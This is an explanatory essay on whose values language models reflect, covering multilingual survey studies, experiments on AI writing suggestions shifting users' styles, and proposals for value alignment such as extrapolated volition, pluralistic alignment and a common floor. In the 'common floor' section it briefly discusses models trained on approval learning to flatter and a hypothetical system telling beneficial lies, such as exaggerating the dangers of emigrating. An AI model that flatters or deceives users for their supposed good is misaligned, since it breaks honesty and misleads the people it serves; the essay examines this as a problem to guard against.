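If models learned local values from the text in each language, people could get those values by asking in their own language. Rystrøm and colleagues tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese with six models, three from OpenAI and three from Google's Gemma family. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic, without naming a country, and correlated the share of imagined respondents in favour with the real share in each population.

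Danish and Dutch are useful cases because most of their speakers live in one country. Prompts in these languages should elicit Danish and Dutch opinion if pretraining text determined the models' values, and American opinion if mostly English post-training did. The results don't fully fit either prediction. Five of the six models were closer to American than to local values in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. All six leaned towards American values in English, but that comparison is less informative because Americans are native English speakers.

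Better language skills did not reliably improve a model's cultural match. In the Gemma family, models with better language skills had a closer match in all four languages, but among OpenAI's models, those with better Dutch had a worse one. The best correlations between a model and a population were only about 0.4, whereas most countries in the study correlate with each other at 0.7 to 0.95. The models' correlations were low partly because they often changed their position when a question was reworded. The consistency of a model's answers predicted its cultural match better than its language skills did.

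Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, covered many more languages with a single model, GPT-4o mini. They asked it to rate how justifiable 13 actions are, from dodging a fare to euthanasia, on a scale from 1 to 10. They used the survey's wording in every language of each country's questionnaire and asked each question ten times. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by how widely each language is used, so English answers made up 77% of Canada's score and French answers 23%.

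The answers varied by language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also understated the differences between WEIRD and other countries, while differences within each group stayed the same or grew slightly. The understatement came mainly from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, on which the model's answers stayed near the WEIRD range in every language. In one passage, Vicario and colleagues call these answers more restrictive than local opinion outside the WEIRD countries. But they define the gap as the population's score minus the model's and report that it was mostly negative, which would make the model more permissive. The model's answers condemned nearly all cheating and bribery everywhere, and its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's do.

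The language of a question affects what a model talks about more than the values it expresses. In the study by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, between 43% and 78% of a model's answers referred to countries where the question's language is official. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that answers still carried recognisable traces of the culture associated with their original language after translation into English. A user who asks in Hindi may therefore get Indian examples but opinions closer to those of Western Europeans. Hindi is a partial exception, since some of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested moved towards traditional and survival values when questioned in that language.

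### Effects on what users write

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each participant wrote four short texts in English, three about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the rest wrote unaided.

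With suggestions, the average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The team then compared aided texts from one country with unaided texts from the other. Indians' writing moved towards Americans' (d = 0.22) more than the reverse (d = 0.12), although both effects are small. A program trained to identify a writer's country was right for 90.6% of texts written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not much better than guessing.

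GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Few Indians changed their topic as a result. Without suggestions, 3 of 24 wrote about Christmas, compared with 5 of 36 with them. The detail changed more, as Indians writing unaided about Diwali described worship and rituals, while those with suggestions wrote more generally about sweets, gifts and family. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%.

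This experiment's statistical tests overstate how certain the rise in similarity is, because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote the texts. Texts from the same country also became more alike, and without a comparison model biased towards India, it is hard to tell the effect of a Western bias from that of a general tendency towards stock phrases.

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) varied the cultural style of AI drafts. They had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write to a supervisor in their own language. Each wrote one email unaided, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. They then counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. Compared with their unaided emails, the Japanese writers'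 emails changed by 3.70 markers with the direct draft but only 0.23 with the indirect one. The Americans' emails changed by 4.90 with the indirect draft and 0.53 with the direct one.

The effect therefore runs both ways, apparently because people's finished emails stayed close to the drafts, whatever the drafts' style. On average, more than 85% of the words in a finished email came from the draft. Everyday effects are probably smaller, because Sakai and colleagues chose the pairs of drafts that differed most and analysed only people who had asked for both drafts. The three models that wrote the drafts were also more indirect when prompted in Japanese, which would reduce the mismatch for a Japanese user.

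Both experiments measured writing, and a person can adopt a more American style without adopting American values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns.

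## Whose values a model should be aligned to

Evidence that models lean towards WEIRD answers does not show that the lean is wrong. Anyone who objects to it needs a view about whose values a model should follow, and the usual phrase, "human values", is little help.

1. To align AI with "human values", developers need a set of values that humans share.
2. People learn much of what they value from their culture, and cultures differ.
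3. The phrase "human values" therefore does not by itself tell developers what to aim at.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 frequently cited papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Most of them never define values and use preferences as a substitute.

The argument supports only a modest conclusion, because people learn much, but not all, of what they value from their culture and may still share some values. Nearly everyone objects to human extinction, for example, which is enough to rule out some AI systems. The problem is more serious the more often a model faces questions that shared values don't settle.

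In a hypothetical case, Lina, who is 30, asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad when her parents want her to stay near them. Within the ethic of autonomy, the decision is Lina's, and her parents' wishes are one thing for her to consider. Within the ethic of community, her duties as a daughter help determine what she should do. Both views are common around the world.

Some disagreements of this kind may come from different beliefs about the facts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, describes a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Lina's parents may likewise object only because they believe that people who emigrate never come back. Similar people can also give different answers because their circumstances differ, since those who live with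 danger have more reason to put security first. Some of the variation in surveys would presumably disappear if everyone had the same information and lived in the same conditions. It is hard, though, to think of a fact that would settle whether a harmless but impure act is wrong.

A value's cultural origin does not show that it is mistaken. Yudkowsky points out that every moral statement has a physical cause, and that this does not make the statement less valid. If medieval marriage rules helped to make Europeans individualistic, as Henrich argues, that is not evidence against individual rights. Nor is the cultural origin of duties to parents evidence against those duties. This does not affect the argument from variation, which is only that the phrase "human values" does not specify which values to choose, not that all values are equally good.

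### Shared human nature and extrapolated volition

People may have more in common than surveys suggest. In a 2008 essay, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky argued that evolution gives all humans nearly the same mental machinery. A complex adaptation needs many genes working together. If it needs six, and 10% of a population carries each one, the chance that a given person has all six is one in a million, so natural selection has almost no opportunity to favour the combination. A gene therefore has to become nearly universal before others that depend on it can spread. On this argument, people everywhere should have the same complex emotions, with a possible exception for differences between the sexes. Tooby and Cosmides defend a similar view in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, while accepting that every person is genetically unique.

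This argument does not extend to learned values. When a reader of the essay asked whether it applied to ideas too, someone replied in the comments that it did not, because people can change many parts of an idea at once. Another reader objected that what all humans share cannot settle a moral dispute between two of them. Lina and her parents presumably have the same inborn capacity to learn norms, but that doesn't determine which norms they should follow.

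Yudkowsky proposed aligning AI to humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". An AI would predict these wishes and act on them where they agree, even if people disagree now. It would give less weight to wishes that are unpredictable, self-contradictory or hard to explain to the person who supposedly has them. Strength would count as well as numbers, so a firm and consistent wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled wish of 60%. Preventing an outcome would require less agreement than bringing one about. By the end of the paper, however, Yudkowsky doubted that such weighting rules belonged in the initial design.

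The proposal is attractive mainly because it gives programmers no larger vote than anyone else and allows for moral progress. Yudkowsky points out that racial segregation on buses is within living memory, and asks which of today's practices will later seem as bad.

The main objection is that reflection may not lead people to agree. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) use the term "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the belief that it would. They cite research in which disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. They add that societies differ over what counts as a good argument, so "better reasoning" is a less neutral standard than it sounds.

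Yudkowsky anticipates part of this objection. He writes that if people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic, the AI should leave the matter open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely". This is a good safeguard against a false consensus, but it leaves developers with no target where people disagree most. Yudkowsky also concedes that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different results, which would give the programmers influence after all. The evidence that Leibo and colleagues cite is not decisive either, since it concerns real people rather than the idealised ones in the proposal.

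Extrapolation could show whether Lina's parents would still object if they knew she would return. If they would, it might not settle the matter. Yudkowsky thought such a system should choose a few background rules for the world rather than manage the details of individual lives, so the proposal offers little guidance for a chatbot.

### Evolved moral intuitions

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, posted on the forum LessWrong by late 2025, looks for common ground in what people already want. It defines human values as evolved preferences about outcomes, including the moral intuitions that help groups cooperate.

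These intuitions provide only a partial ordering of outcomes. They rank "Lina goes" and "Lina stays" above "everyone dies", but they do not rank going against staying. A model could score going, staying and extinction at 2, 1 and 0, or at 1, 2 and 0, and be compatible with them either way. The proposal allows for this, and leaves societies free to balance individual rights against group cohesion in different ways. It could therefore help to rule out catastrophes, but it would leave most of the disagreements in the World Values Survey unsettled.

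Under the proposal, all humans count equally, on the grounds that people evolved a sense of fairness towards members of their own group, and that trade and industry have made the whole world one group. A commenter objected that evolved intuitions favour one's own tribe, and that universalism is "a late and strange development" which seems obvious only to people such as present-day Californians, the "weirdest of the WEIRD".

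The author replied that this was true on the savannah, but that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances, where extinction would be permanent, intelligent people should treat the whole species as their tribe. The commenter answered that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other now. The objection succeeds, at least against the claim that universalism comes from evolved intuitions. The author's reply gives a practical reason to cooperate with everyone, which a person could accept without caring about everyone equally.

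The proposal also relies on something like extrapolated volition when evolved preferences cause harm in modern conditions, as the taste for sugar does. In those cases, it faces the same doubts about convergence.

### Pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means trying to make AI serve people whose values differ, rather than aligning it to one set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it. The first, Overton pluralism, is named after the "Overton window", the range of views the public finds acceptable at a given time.

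| Form | What the model does | What Lina gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all reasonable answers | The case for going and the case for staying | Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from a chosen perspective | Advice from within a tradition she names | The answer may be a stereotype of that tradition |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | "Stay" with a 70% chance, if 70% of that population would say so | Someone has to choose the population |

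Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large groups of people agree with it. Counting too many answers as reasonable would give weak views the same standing as strong ones, so they suggest that models also state how much support each answer has. Distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to simulate a survey, but a distributionally pluralistic model would be a poor adviser, because the advice Lina received would depend on chance.

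Researchers still use this scheme. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes cultural alignment as a popular use of steerable models, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train a single small model to offer several perspectives. But the scheme does not specify whose perspectives to include.

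Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, propose aligning models to cultural communities. They argue that individual preferences alone cannot determine how to behave in situations that depend on relationships and shared expectations, such as Lina's. Their dataset, Re³Culture, covers more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in standard value questionnaires, then said which values they would put first in specific situations, including family ones.

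The questionnaires predicted these priorities only weakly, and the priorities could reverse from one topic to another. Someone who endorses independence in general may still put family first when a parent objects to a move. This is a problem for setting a model's target from survey averages, and it weakens surveys as evidence of how much people disagree in practice. However, the dataset probably overstates the differences between communities, because participants answered only questions they had rated as culturally distinctive.

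The main objection to aligning a model to a community's values is that the community's members disagree. In each of the five countries in the Community Alignment study, people's choices were spread across the whole Inglehart-Welzel map. If most people in Lina's community think she should stay, a model that follows the community takes her parents' side. Yao and colleagues partly avoid this problem by keeping each participant's answers and defining the target as the community's whole range of judgments, but that range doesn't determine how the model should answer Lina.

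Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, would replace the question of how to align AI with human values. They ask instead "How can we live together?" In their image, society is a patchwork quilt whose patches have different norms, and conventions, courts and legislatures are the stitching. They recommend four principles for AI:

- Systems should know the situation they are used in.
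- Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use.
- Systems should keep adapting to feedback.
- Many overlapping authorities, from users to regulators, should share control.

Unlike extrapolated volition, this approach explains how people cooperate without agreeing. It is weakest when conflicts arise within a community or between communities. Lina belongs to her parents' community and may soon join another. Whoever sets the norms of a community's chatbot also gains power over members who dissent. Leibo and colleagues reply that communities would have to respect "broader societal constraints", and that pluralism often relies on widely held rules, such as the condemnation of war crimes, which they regard as practical and historically contingent rather than timeless truths. But the approach still needs limits that apply to every community.

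### A common floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, make such limits the main target of alignment. Their floor consists of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence, meaning how well the system solves the user's actual problem, is the objective, and the other three are constraints. They propose that the model should choose the most competent response that is accurate, honest and lawful, and that it can refuse if no useful response qualifies. Above the floor, models may differ in language, manner and how they make a wide range of legitimate value trade-offs.

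Their best argument is that a model trained on approval learns to flatter, because raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, even though users say they want accuracy and honesty. Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a constraint because a system that aimed only at good outcomes would learn to tell beneficial lies. Such a system might exaggerate the dangers of living abroad if it calculated that Lina would be happier at home.

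Leibo and colleagues would object that no floor is neutral. They borrow a distinction between "thick" moralities, which belong to particular communities, and "thin" principles, which are supposed to hold everywhere, and they argue that anyone who writes down thin principles brings in assumptions from a thick morality. Kazeev and Phan reply that the floor expresses what people themselves want from AI when they reflect on it, and that developers can check each part against something other than approval, such as whether a model's forecasts come true.

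The reply works better for accuracy than for the rest. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that their ban on helping with bribery would conflict with local norms in places where bribes are an ordinary way to get things done. The appeal to what people want on reflection also resembles extrapolated volition and has the same uncertainty.

Competence raises a subtler difficulty, because the model has to know which outcome counts as a success. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal decides this. In Lina's case, the model would give her accurate information about pay, visas and her parents' likely needs, then help her pursue what she wants most. This is sensible advice by the ethic of autonomy, but by the ethic of community, letting Lina's goal decide already settles the dispute in her favour.

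Human rights are another candidate for the minimum standard. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia) tested whether less WEIRD models give answers that violate them more often. Three language models judged whether survey answers from five models violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of regional charters from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa. The less WEIRD models, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers judged to be violations. Some models agreed, for instance, that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man".

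This is weak evidence of a general trade-off. The models, which also included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3, are several generations old, and they differ in much more than how WEIRD they are. Three of the tested models also served as the judges. Their judgments matched manual checks 91% of the time, so uneven errors could produce a gap of this size.

The study's use of human rights as a measure is also open to dispute, because it will tend to favour WEIRD models if human rights express a Western tradition. The regional charters partly answer this objection, although governments adopted them and their citizens may disagree with them. The study does show that developers who want a model to reflect more of the world's opinions have to decide what to do about opinions that deny some people equal standing.

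### Values that change

A model aligned to people's values today may not fit their values later. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were widespread a few decades ago may now be unacceptable. A model permanently aligned with the majority of that time would have preserved those views, and one permanently aligned with today's majority could likewise preserve current views.

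Regular updates would solve only part of the problem, because talking to AI systems every day may change people's values. A model updated to match current opinion would then partly reflect its own influence on users. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". If models made users everywhere somewhat more individualistic, the models would look better aligned in later surveys even though they had not changed.

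One response, which Großmann attributes to Gabriel and Keeling, is to align AI with principles chosen through a fair process instead of a fixed list of values. People could then revise the principles as their views change. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but objects that the problem then becomes how to define a fair process. That is still some progress, because people who disagree about Lina's duties might agree on how to decide what a chatbot may tell her. But societies also differ on who should have a say and how much weight to give elders, experts or majorities.

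### What developers say they aim for

Developers have to choose values for their models while these disputes continue. Anthropic uses Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model uses written principles to generate some of the training feedback. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company described this method as value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated the claim.

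OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. OpenAI writes that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". In the 2025 versions of the Spec, OpenAI's own rules took priority over instructions from developers who build products on its models, and developers' instructions took priority over users' instructions. Users could still change many default behaviours.

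That arrangement sets a floor and allows variation above it, but the variation depends more on individual instructions than on culture. If Lina asked for advice that puts her family first, a model following these rules would normally give it. The model would weigh her parents' wishes mainly to the extent that she asked it to.
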